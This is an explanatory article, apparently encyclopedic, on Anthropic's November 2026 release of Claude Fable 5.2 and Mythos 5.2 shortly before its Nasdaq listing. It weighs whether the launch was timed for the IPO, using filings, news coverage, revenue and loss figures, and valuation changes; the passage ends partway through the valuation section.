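# The launch of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic's stock market listing

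## The two models, the listing and the order of events

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are two versions of an artificial intelligence model that the San Francisco company Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. Ten days later, on 19 November, Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange. This listing was its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public. By then, revenue growth had slowed and investors were cutting their valuations of Anthropic. Many news reports mentioned the launch and the listing together, but the close dates alone don't establish whether the listing shaped the launch.

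Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires such companies to balance their stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people their conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

### What Anthropic released

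Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable has strong blocks on cybersecurity and biology work. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), these blocks allow the company to open it to all users. Mythos has fewer blocks. Organisations that want it for security work or biomedical research have to apply through one of two verification programmes.

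When a safeguard on Fable flags a question, most Claude applications pass it to a less capable Anthropic model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that developers who build on Fable through the company's programming interface have to set up this fallback themselves. On launch day, "all users" meant subscribers on paid Claude plans and developers using Anthropic's own platform or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

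Anthropic charges developers by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. Version 5.2 cost $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output, down from $10 and $50 for version 5.1. It also produced output up to 30% faster, and customers could pay double for a mode up to two and a half times as fast. A job in which the model reads a million tokens and writes 200,000 cost $20 on version 5.1, $16 on version 5.2 and $8 on Opus 5.5, Anthropic's cheaper model.

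Anthropic still recommended that customers start with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and office work, and reserve Fable for the hardest technical jobs. The cost of a task depends on the number of tokens used as well as the price per token, and one model may need far more tokens than another for the same task. Franzen cited an example from the system card, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities, tests and risks. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether code is good enough to merge into a real software project, Fable 5.2 at its "High" setting cost an average of $6.72 per task, while Opus 5.5 at its maximum setting cost $12.82 for nearly the same score. Fable at its maximum setting cost $44.70 and scored worse than it did one setting lower.

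Fable 5.2 improved considerably on version 5.1. Its best score on FrontierCode 2.0 rose from 32.4% to 49.1%, and its score on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, rose from 17.9% to 41.3%. Either Fable or Mythos led on 13 of the 15 lines in Anthropic's comparison table. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did better on business workflows, and Opus 5.5 was slightly ahead on one of two measures of office work. Anthropic chose the tests, and some of the comparisons are loose. In the FrontierCode result, for example, Fable ran at a higher effort setting than Carbon did. Even so, the gains were large enough to give Anthropic reason to release the model whether or not it was about to sell shares.

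### How a US listing proceeds

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, on a form called S-1. Most of the form is the prospectus, in which the company describes its business, accounts and risks to investors.

A company may start this process by submitting a draft that only the SEC's staff see and comment on. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted such a draft. This gave it "the option to go public" once the SEC finished its review, and whether it did so would depend on market conditions.

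Anthropic's public filing, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), came almost five months later and is dated 26 October. The company had not yet decided how many shares to offer or at what price (Anthropic, 2026). On the same day, Primack (2026), in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, took the filing as a sign that trading could begin before Thanksgiving (26 November).

After the public filing, a company usually files amendments to fill in missing information. Anthropic filed its first on 2 November. It added third-quarter results, but the cover still had blanks for the price and the number of shares, and a warning to investors that the information was "not complete and may be changed".

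Next comes the roadshow, the days of meetings in which the company and its banks present the offering to large investors. A company that began with a confidential draft must make the prospectus and all its earlier drafts public at least 15 days before the roadshow starts, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, an investors' guide that predates the October filing. Anthropic (2026) opened its roadshow on 10 November, 15 days after its 26 October filing and the earliest date the rule allowed. The timetable had looked less certain earlier in the year, when the same guide described a late September pricing as possible and reported that prediction markets favoured October.

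Around the start of the roadshow, a company announces the price range within which it expects to sell its shares. Anthropic offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The range is not binding, but it gives investors something to respond to, and the banks then use investors' orders to decide whether to go higher or lower.

A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares, so it depends on which shares are counted. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) started from the 13.09 billion shares that would exist after the sale, which are worth about $1.02 trillion at $78 each. Adding employees' options and the shares Anthropic had promised them brings the figure to about $1.24 trillion. *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026) gave a higher figure at the same share price. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) described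 that figure as fully diluted, meaning that it includes shares that do not exist yet but could. Because the three figures count different shares, a reader who compares one writer's figure from before the launch with another's from after it can easily find a rise or fall that never happened.

When the roadshow ends, the company and its banks fix the final price, and the SEC declares the registration effective, which it must do before anyone may sell the shares. Both happened on 18 November. Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83, five dollars above the top of its range, and enlarged the offering from 825 million shares to 980 million. All the additional shares came from the company. The whole sale was worth about $81 billion, of which about $79 billion went to Anthropic before the banks' fees and the rest to selling stockholders. Trading opened on 19 November.

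| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from launch | Primary document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Confidential draft of the prospectus | −161 | Anthropic's statement on the draft |
| 26 October | Public prospectus | −14 | Anthropic's Form S-1 |
| 2 November | Amendment with third-quarter results | −7 | Anthropic's Amendment No. 1 |
| 9 November | Launch of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 0 | Anthropic's launch announcement |
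| 10 November | Price range; roadshow opens | +1 | Anthropic's roadshow announcement |
| 18 November | Final price; registration takes effect | +9 | Anthropic's pricing announcement |
| 19 November | First trading on Nasdaq | +10 | The same announcement, which gave the date in advance |

Anthropic released the models less than 17 hours before it announced the roadshow. Franzen published at 11:55 a.m. Pacific time on 9 November, less than an hour after the models came out, and the roadshow announcement was online by 3:32 the next morning. Parekh wrote that a different set of terms went out to banks late on the 9th and came back within hours. The offering that Anthropic filed on the 10th was slightly smaller and cheaper. So Anthropic was releasing the models and settling the terms of a large share sale on the same day. It is hard to believe that the company's leaders were unaware of one while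 they worked on the other, but the overlap does not show whether they moved either date because of the other.

### Three claims about the launch

*Anthropic launches powerful new models ahead of Wall Street debut*, a wire story in Japan Today, said Anthropic announced the models "as the company prepares for" its IPO. This is literally correct, but it means only that the launch and the IPO preparations were happening in the same month. Readers may well conclude that the launch helped the listing, or that Anthropic arranged it for that purpose, which are separate claims that need different evidence.

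**The launch came before the listing, but after the listing process had begun.** The models came out after the public prospectus and the third-quarter results, but before the price range, the roadshow, the final price and the first trade. Investors who attended the roadshow could therefore try a new model, or read what others made of it, before they placed an order.

The claim that **the launch helped the listing** is about effects, so it could be true even if nobody at Anthropic planned it. It is true if investors paid more for the shares, or ordered more of them, than they would have without the new models. Sales of version 5.2 cannot have been the reason, because the latest quarter in the prospectus had ended on 30 September. Any help must have come from investors' expectations about the future. The price cut complicates this, because cheaper tokens bring in less money unless customers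 buy more of them.

We can learn little about the launch's effect from the share prices alone. It would help to have estimates of Anthropic's value from just before and just after 9 November, based on the same number of shares, along with investors' own accounts of why they bought and data on how other AI companies' shares moved in those days. Nolan noted that the top of the range was well short of the $2 trillion some people had floated weeks earlier, and that AI stocks were selling off. Associated Press' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion at the final price. Scaling up Nolan's $1.4 trillion for the extra five dollars a share, a gain of about 6%, gives roughly the same figure. A well-received model could have produced that gain, but so could a recovering market or banks that had set the range low in order to beat it. Anthropic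 also published the range the day after the launch, so the starting figure may already have included some of the launch's effect.

The claim that **Anthropic timed or hurried the launch for the listing** is about the company's reasons, so it could be true even if the launch did nothing for the share price. It also combines two accusations that can conflict. Timing a launch means picking a convenient day from among those on which the model is ready, which may mean holding back a finished model. Hurrying a launch means releasing a model before doing the work the company would normally do. For readers concerned about safety, hurrying is a much more serious charge.

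The best evidence on either point would be planning documents or messages from inside Anthropic, or testimony from people who took part in the decision. Without these, a launch date that breaks with the company's usual schedule would be indirect evidence of deliberate timing. Tests that Anthropic shortened or skipped, or known faults that it would ordinarily have fixed first, would be indirect evidence of hurrying.

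Anthropic had the opportunity to time the launch around its listing. It knew from 26 October when a roadshow could begin at the earliest, and it launched the models one day before then. But this is weak evidence that the timing was deliberate, because such opportunities were frequent. Version 5.1 had come out on 1 September (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Version 5 had come out on 9 June (Constantin, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the public*, 2026), eight days after the confidential draft. The version 5 launch was therefore also close to a step in the listing, although the first trade was still more than five months away.

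## What news reports said about the launch and the listing

Several reports on the day of the launch, 9 November, mentioned Anthropic's coming share sale, and a few suggested why the company wanted a new model on the market. None cited a person or document showing that Anthropic had chosen the date to suit the offering, though the reporters were in a position to ask the company, its banks or its investors.

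### AFP's account

Japan Today ran a story from Agence France-Presse (AFP), a news agency that sells its reports to other outlets. The story was online by 6 a.m. on 10 November in Japan, which was 1 p.m. on launch day in San Francisco, so investors could read it before Anthropic opened its roadshow.

AFP opened with the models' speed, price and safeguards. It then recalled that in June the US Commerce Department, citing national security, had ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using the first versions of Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic had withdrawn both models days after launching them. The department lifted its controls weeks later.

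The other ten of the story's sixteen paragraphs are about the share sale and the market. AFP wrote that Anthropic was aiming to list in the week of 16 November and might raise up to $100 billion, which would be a record. The likely valuation was above $1 trillion, though estimates had fallen from a high of $2 trillion. Anthropic's sales growth had slowed while it competed with OpenAI and with cheaper models, many of them Chinese, and it had made an operating loss in the third quarter. Other companies' quarterly results had made investors nervous about how much US technology giants were spending on AI. Democrats had just won back Congress, which raised the prospect of tougher regulation, and ballot measures against data centres threatened the growth plans of Anthropic and its rivals.

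AFP linked the launch to the listing with the phrases "ahead of" in its headline and "as the company prepares for" in its first sentence. AFP used "as" to mean "while" in that sentence, but to mean "because" when it wrote that Anthropic lost money "as it paid more for short-term computing capacity". A quick reader could easily take the first sentence to mean that Anthropic launched the models because of the listing. AFP cited a securities filing for the revenue and Anthropic for the speed and price, but it cited nobody on the choice of date.

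The story was also mixed publicity for the offering. Fund managers who read it just before the roadshow learned that Anthropic had a faster and cheaper model, but the story also covered slower growth, a loss and a shrinking valuation at length.

### Reports that suggested a motive

Reuters went further than AFP by saying what Anthropic wanted. Its story, which Dunya News ran as *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up* (2026), described Anthropic as a company that "seeks to strengthen its position" in the AI market ahead of its IPO. Reuters gave no source for this claim. It could mean that Anthropic wanted a stronger position so that its shares would sell well, or that it wanted one as any company does and happened to have an IPO coming.

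Later in the story, Reuters used almost the same words about Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, describing its October release as part of a wider range of products "ahead of a planned IPO". If the phrase fits an October release as well as a November one, it does little to explain why Anthropic chose 9 November. Reuters also described a pressure unrelated to the listing, which was that OpenAI, Google and Meta were all releasing models to attract developers and business customers.

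In the Dubai newspaper Gulf News, Pereira's *Anthropic cuts prices as Fable, Mythos 5.2 go live* reported, without naming a source, that Anthropic "is said to be sharpening its position" against OpenAI before the offering. The source may simply be the Reuters story, since the article describes the two models in nearly the same terms and also mentions the October release of Haiku. Pereira was more exact than most about the timing and correctly placed the launch "on the eve of" the roadshow, but this describes only the order of events.

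Gulf News gave Pereira's article three headlines. Readers who opened the page saw that Anthropic had launched the models "before IPO". The headline written for search engines included "Ahead of $100 Billion IPO", a figure that does not appear in the article's text. The headline shown with shared links was about price cuts and did not mention the IPO. So whether readers saw the launch linked to the share sale depended partly on how they found the article.

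Beside it, Gulf News linked to an earlier story headlined "Anthropic warns of 'catastrophic AI risks' ahead of $100 billion IPO". Headline writers in those weeks used "ahead of" to date Anthropic news relative to the listing, and few readers would think Anthropic had issued the warning to sell shares.

Forlini (2026) made the best case for a commercial motive in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, a report for the business magazine Fortune. Forlini called the launch "critical for Anthropic as it seeks to re-accelerate revenue growth" after a slow third quarter, and described the models as Anthropic's response to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in early September. Fable's standard prices were 20% below Astra's. Anthropic charged 20 cents per million cached tokens (text the system has already processed and stored for reuse), while OpenAI charged $1. Customers who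 repeatedly send the same long documents would save the most.

Forlini also wrote that price mattered at the time because OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, had been gaining on Anthropic's Claude Code, the early leader. Codex was gaining because it was cheaper, according to an October report in The Information that Forlini cited. A cheaper and better Fable might win back some of the programmers who had chosen Codex.

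This is a plausible reason for Anthropic to want version 5.2 out soon. But the only document Forlini cited for the slowdown was Anthropic's prospectus, and slower growth does not show that the company launched a model in response. Anthropic would have had the same motive without a listing, because any company losing programmers to a cheaper rival has reason to act. The listing may still have added to the pressure, since investors pay for future growth and a company about to meet them has an extra reason to show where it will come from. Forlini's evidence fits a launch aimed at customers, investors, or both.

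### Reports that led with the product

The Indian news agency IANS led with the models in a story that Free Press Journal printed as *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. It covered their ability to work alone for hours or days, a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that nearly 1,000 copies of the model produced in 30 hours, and the new prices. Only the last few paragraphs were about the share offering. IANS wrote that Anthropic would probably start marketing its shares on 10 November, citing "multiple reports" that it did not name.

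IANS did not link the two subjects, even with an "as". It also gave out-of-date revenue figures, for the six months to June, although Anthropic had published its third-quarter results a week before the launch. IANS reported that investors had lowered their valuations, but it did not report that growth had slowed, which Forlini's explanation depends on.

*Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026), published on the consumer technology site Android Authority, did not mention the listing. It compared Fable's coding scores with those of its rivals, reported that Fable had more than doubled Astra's score on Anthropic's own run of a robotics test, and said that subscribers would get extra Fable usage that week. *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026), published on the trade site SiliconANGLE, concentrated on technical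 results. It reported that 1,000 agents running on Fable wrote an operating system in about eight days, and that Mythos accurately modelled the protein shells of 28 of 34 harmless viruses of a kind that some gene therapies use to deliver their contents.

Anthropic opened its announcement by describing what the models could do, who could use them and what they cost. The opening did not mention the share sale, so reporters who connected the launch to the listing did not get that connection from it.

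| Report | Words that join launch and listing | Motive suggested | Source given for the motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFP, in Japan Today | "as the company prepares for" | None | None |
| Reuters, in Dunya News | "ahead of its planned" IPO | A stronger position in the AI market | None |
| Pereira | "on the eve of" the roadshow | A sharper position against OpenAI | "Is said to be", with no speaker |
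| Forlini | "last big releases before its IPO" | Faster revenue growth | Anthropic's prospectus, for the slowdown only |
| IANS, in Free Press Journal | None; the IPO comes at the end | None | None |
| Gangwar | None; no mention of the IPO | None | None |

### One story under several names

Anyone who searched for news of the launch on 10 November could have overestimated how many reporters had linked it to the listing. News agencies license their text to other outlets, which may change the headline, the spelling and sometimes the byline. The AFP story appeared on at least four sites. The South African broadcaster eNCA credited it to AFP and named the reporter, Sara Bloomberg, whose surname a hurried reader could mistake for the news agency Bloomberg. TechCentral, an Irish trade site, listed one of its own writers as the author in the page's data and credited AFP only at the bottom.

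The Indian newspaper Deccan Chronicle credited the story to Reuters. This looks like a mistake, because the headline and opening paragraphs are AFP's and differ from the Reuters text that Dunya News carried. A reader who compared the Deccan Chronicle with Japan Today could think that Reuters and AFP had independently described the launch in the same words.

Small errors show that the reports have a common origin. Japan Today and TechCentral both printed "These raised concerned about", where eNCA had the correct "concerns". TechCentral also dropped a word from AFP's sentence on price, so its version described the new models as "costing 20%".

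Other sites republished IANS's story, as they did AFP's. The agency published IANS's *Anthropic unveils two new Claude 5.2 models for advanced coding, cybersecurity* (2026) at about 12:40 p.m. Indian time. Prokerala's *Anthropic unveils two new Claude 5.2 models for advanced coding, cybersecurity* (2026) carried the same text five minutes later, and Free Press Journal had its copy up by 1:53 p.m. These three pages and the four AFP pages contain only two separate stories.

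Four outlets repeated AFP's phrase "ahead of", but this does not strengthen the case for a link between the launch and the listing, because the wording was one agency's choice and not the result of each outlet's own enquiries. The copies still matter because they presented the launch and the listing together to readers in Japan, South Africa, India and Ireland within a day.

### Whether anyone explained the date

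The reporters don't cite any Anthropic employee, banker or investor, named or unnamed, as saying that the company chose 9 November because of the offering. They also don't quote Anthropic denying it or say that they asked the company about it.

AFP would very probably have written the same story if the date had been a coincidence. The IPO was days away and would be the largest on record, so a business reporter would have mentioned it in any article about Anthropic that week. AFP's wording is therefore almost no evidence for one explanation over the other. The Reuters sentence about what Anthropic "seeks" is slightly better evidence, because a reporter might have based it on a private conversation. But a reporter could as easily have inferred it from the competition and the timing, and Reuters gave readers no way to tell which.

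The reports are more useful as a record of what investors could have read before placing their orders. By the evening of 9 November, AFP and Fortune had each published an article reporting both a cheaper, stronger model and a slower third quarter. We don't know from the reports how many investors read either article, or whether any ordered more shares as a result.

Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) quotes Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research and labs, on why the company released Fable 5 in June. She said it was "feeling more confident with our safety guardrails in place". An executive has an interest in giving such a reason, so it would need checking against the company's tests, but it did come from a named person. No one at Anthropic gave a comparable explanation in the November reports. That silence is hard to interpret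 because securities law limits what a company may say in public around an offering, and executives with an ordinary reason for the date might have kept it to themselves.

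## Revenue growth and losses in Anthropic's filings

Forlini's case for a commercial motive starts from a slow third quarter. The slowdown was public almost four weeks before Fable 5.2 came out. Anthropic told investors at a private meeting on 14 October that third-quarter revenue was about $16.8 billion, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic says revenue jumped to nearly $17 billion last quarter* reported the figure the next day. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) covered the filed accounts a week before the launch.

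### Growth that was both fast and slowing

Recognised revenue is the sales a company counts in a period under accounting rules. In the table below, the 2026 figures come from *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. The figure for the third quarter of 2025 comes from *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (Ehsan, 2026). The figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 is the full year's $4.585 billion minus $2.545 billion for the first nine months.

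| Quarter | Recognised revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Revenue added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $1.382 billion | 76% | $0.6 billion |
| Q4 2025 | $2.040 billion | 48% | $0.7 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $4.731 billion | 132% | $2.7 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $11.555 billion | 144% | $6.8 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $16.956 billion | 47% | $5.4 billion |

The first growth rate depends on a figure of $787 million for the second quarter of 2025, which Fortune (2026) took from investor documents seen by Bloomberg. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) points out that the 2026 accounts are unaudited.

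Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12.3 times what it had been a year earlier, a rise of 1,127%. That figure compounds the growth of four quarters (1.48 × 2.32 × 2.44 × 1.47 ≈ 12.3). Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter itself, much less than the 132% and 144% of the two quarters before it, but annual growth stayed high because it included those quarters.

Even in the slower quarter, revenue grew 47%, a rate that would multiply it by more than four and a half in a year. Four quarters of 144% growth would multiply revenue by about 36, taking it from the second quarter's level to over $400 billion a quarter by mid-2027. Growth had to slow at some point, and Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus, as quoted in MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026): "We do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates".

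A falling growth rate is weak evidence of trouble, because the same dollar increase is a smaller percentage of a larger total. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, made the better argument that Anthropic also added fewer dollars in the third quarter than in the second. Using the preliminary revenue figure, Blodget put the increases at $5.2 billion in the third quarter and $6.8 billion in the second. The filed accounts raise the third-quarter increase to $5.4 billion, which is still smaller than the second quarter's. But one weak quarter has been a poor guide to the next. Growth had dropped to 48% at the end of 2025, and then revenue more than doubled in each of the following two quarters.

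### What run-rate revenue adds

Before the prospectus, outsiders followed Anthropic's sales mainly through run-rate revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year. Anthropic reported run-rate revenue of about $9 billion at the end of 2025, more than $30 billion by 6 April and more than $47 billion in May (Willison, 2026).

Anthropic defines its run-rate in the prospectus. According to Ehsan, it multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds one month's subscription fees multiplied by 12. A company with $5 billion of usage fees in 28 days and $1.3 billion of subscription fees in a month would have a run-rate of about $81 billion. AIFlow (2026) described the same formula in May, so Anthropic does not seem to have changed its method for the listing.

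Multiplying a quarter's recognised revenue by four gives a rough check on the reported run-rates. The Next Web's *Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* noted that the second quarter comes to about $46 billion on this basis, close to the $47 billion run-rate of May. The third quarter comes to $67.8 billion. Anthropic had told shareholders that its run-rate was $65 billion in July, and Ehsan calculated about $71 billion for 30 September, which puts the midpoint at $68 billion.

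Run-rate growth slowed after July, from 38% between May and July to about 9% between July and the end of September. The run-rate then rose by 14% in October alone, to about $81 billion. On 15 October, Blodget wrote that the company "barely grew from July to September", which was roughly right, but growth was already picking up again.

Version 5.2 came out too late to have caused the October rise, but investors learned of both at almost the same time. Anthropic had left the October run-rate blank on 2 November and filled it in with *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the SEC accepted at 6:29 a.m. Eastern time the day after the launch. If investor interest in the shares rose that day, the new figure could explain it as well as the launch could.

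The $81 billion run rate comes from internal data that no outside party has verified, and it is neither a forecast nor an accounting figure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). One strong month can raise it substantially. It can also include fees from customers who Anthropic later finds broke its usage rules. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

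### An operating loss and a much larger net loss

Anthropic reported an operating loss, the loss from running the business, of $567 million for the third quarter. Its net loss, which also includes financing items, was $23.291 billion, about 40 times as large.

The operating loss followed an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, the only profitable quarter of the last seven. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, faster than revenue grew. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power used under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity.

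Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion instead of a loss. The company's own adjusted measure, which excludes both these charges and employees' pay in shares, was a profit of $2.463 billion. That was slightly more than in the second quarter, but it fell from 19% of revenue to 15%. Sacra puts operating cash flow at $6.6 billion for the first nine months, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier.

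Most of the net loss comes from a rise in the estimated value of Anthropic's convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. For example, if a company borrows $10 billion on notes that convert into a billion shares, and the share price rises from $10 to $30, the notes are then worth $30 billion. If the company carries the notes at their current value, it reports a debt of $30 billion and records the $20 billion increase as a loss, even though it hasn't paid out any money. The debt disappears when the lenders exchange the notes for shares.

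Under this accounting, a company can report a bigger loss because investors think it is worth more. Anthropic recorded $21.936 billion of such charges in the third quarter on convertible notes, related derivatives and SAFEs, which are agreements to issue shares later in return for money now. These charges and the operating loss account for all but about $0.8 billion of the net loss.

The nine-month totals follow the same pattern. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reported a net loss of $104 billion, of which $94 billion was the accounting charge. The operating loss for those months was $1.26 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, dismissed the first half's $80 billion loss as "the stock going up" and regarded the notes as already converted in practice. That seems right for judging whether Anthropic's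 business was failing. The net loss gave Anthropic no reason to need a new model in November.

### Computing costs and $900 billion of commitments

Computing costs are a more serious burden. Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half of the year. It earned $1.72 of revenue for each dollar of this spending, down from $2.08 in the second quarter. Revenue rose by 47% between the two quarters, which implies that computing costs rose by about 78%. The spending covers more than serving customers, so the ratio does not measure the profit margin on each sale.

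Anthropic has signed large long-term contracts to replace expensive short-term capacity. Its purchase commitments and leases totaled about $895.4 billion in the amendment of 2 November and $900.9 billion in the amendment of 10 November. The newer total is about 13 times annualized third-quarter revenue. According to EconoTimes, about $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September, $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Some contracts require Anthropic to pay for a minimum amount of capacity whether or not it uses it.

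The first year's payments are slightly larger than a year of sales at the third-quarter rate. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the payments average about $117 billion a year. Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit on 30 September, so it was in no danger of missing a payment that winter. But it needs several more years of strong growth to meet contracts of this size, which gives it a reason to keep improving its models.

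### Explanations of the slowdown

Anthropic quantified only one cause of the slower growth. It estimated that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Adding that back would raise the third quarter's growth from 47% to about 52%, still far below 144%. Even this probably overstates the effect, because lower prices must have increased usage somewhat.

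A Chinese-language summary of brokers' research, 中财网's *Anthropic缓存降价拖累增速 企业份额反超OpenAI* (2026), named price cuts as the main cause. It put the loss at almost $40 billion of annualised revenue, mostly from a 60% cut in the price of cached text from September. That figure is hard to believe, because it works out to about $3.3 billion a month, while Anthropic's estimate for the whole quarter was $600 million. The same research found that daily token use in October was 1.5 to 1.8 times the third-quarter level, which fits the recovery in the run-rate better.

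**OpenAI's models** are the most common explanation. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, summarised a Financial Times report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen 35% in the quarter to date, to more than $40 billion, after it released GPT-5.6 in July. Mowshowitz wrote that GPT-6 Astra was impressive and that Anthropic had been through "a rough patch" in practical model quality. The revenue figure is good evidence that OpenAI was recovering, but it doesn't show how much of the new business would otherwise have gone to Anthropic, because both companies were growing.

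**Cheaper models** may have hurt Anthropic by taking customers and holding down prices. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, reported that Chinese developers of open models were competing for customers on price. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) argued that models anyone can download limit what the leading companies can charge, even if few customers switch. Neither source gave a figure for Anthropic's lost sales.

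Better data show customers avoiding Anthropic's most expensive model. A Chinese version of the Financial Times story, 金融界's *Anthropic旗舰AI模型遇冷，低成本竞品大行其道* (2026), used spending records from Ramp, a payments company with about 70,000 business customers. More than two months after its release, Fable 5 accounted for only about 11% of what those businesses spent on Anthropic's tools. Investors and analysts blamed its price and said older models were good enough for most work. Much of the money went instead to Anthropic's cheaper Opus 4.8, so those customers still paid Anthropic, but less. Willison's breakdown for July puts Opus 4.8's share at 28% and Fable 5's at 8%.

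Mowshowitz also blamed **customers' dislike of recent Claude models**, naming Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and their concerns about how long Anthropic retains data from Fable. Mowshowitz follows the models closely but gave no survey or sales data to support this. The claim fits poorly with Ramp's figures, in which Opus 4.8 was by far the most popular Claude model in July, although customers can dislike a model for some time before they replace it.

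Some of the slowdown may have come from a few very large customers. Huxiu reported that Meta and Microsoft had begun to use more of their own AI tools. Sacra's figures don't name customers but are consistent with this. The five largest accounted for about 25% of revenue over nine months but 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half if they were the same five. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) cited a later Ramp index of more than 85,000 US businesses, in which spending by the heaviest AI spenders peaked in July. That index covers AI spending generally, so the slowdown may have been partly due to big customers cutting back on every supplier.

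There is little evidence for **seasonality**. Mowshowitz mentioned claims that customers use AI less in the third quarter but did not say who made them. October's recovery is consistent with those claims, but a year earlier growth was faster in the third quarter (76%) than in the fourth (48%). One previous year is too little to settle the question, especially for a company changing this quickly.

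Huxiu reported that Anthropic also deliberately gave up some revenue connected with distillation, the practice of training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. Nobody has published the amount. OpenAI's recovery and cautious spending by large customers are the best-supported explanations for the slowdown, but the published figures don't show how much each explanation accounts for.

### The case for an urgent launch

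A slow quarter would make a new model urgent if Anthropic expected the model to raise revenue soon, and there is some reason to think it did. According to Huxiu's account of a Reuters report, investors who attended the October meeting said Anthropic still expected a run-rate of $110 billion by the end of the year. Reaching that from $81 billion would take 36% growth in two months, or 16% to 17% a month, slightly more than October's 14%. Releasing a better and cheaper Fable in early November, rather than in January, could help close the gap in time.

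But Fable was a poor way to raise revenue quickly. After the 20% price cut, customers had to use 25% more tokens to keep its sales level. If Fable's share of spending was still near the 8–11% that Ramp recorded in the summer, doubling its sales would have raised Anthropic's revenue by about a tenth. Anthropic may well have hoped for a larger increase, since the lower price addresses the complaint that Fable 5 was too expensive. But it also had to find the computing power to serve any new demand while it was already paying extra for short-term capacity.

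The listing depended on what Anthropic could show investors at the roadshow, and the third-quarter accounts were no longer its latest evidence. Its leaders very probably knew about October's recovery when they released Fable 5.2, since they published the figure the next morning. They already had better growth news for investors, with or without a new model.

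## How investors' valuations fell, and what happened after the launch

Investors had been lowering their valuations of Anthropic for about a month when it launched Fable 5.2, despite better sales in October. The figures they discussed fell from $2 trillion in early October to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion on 6 November, three days before the launch. On 18 November Anthropic sold shares at a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Valuations were lowest just before the launch and rose just after it, as we would expect if the launch helped the listing, but the stock market, the news about Anthropic's sales and the terms of the offering also changed in the same few days.

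### From $965 billion to $2 trillion and back

On 28 May Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. This figure is firmer than most of the later ones because investors bought shares at that price.

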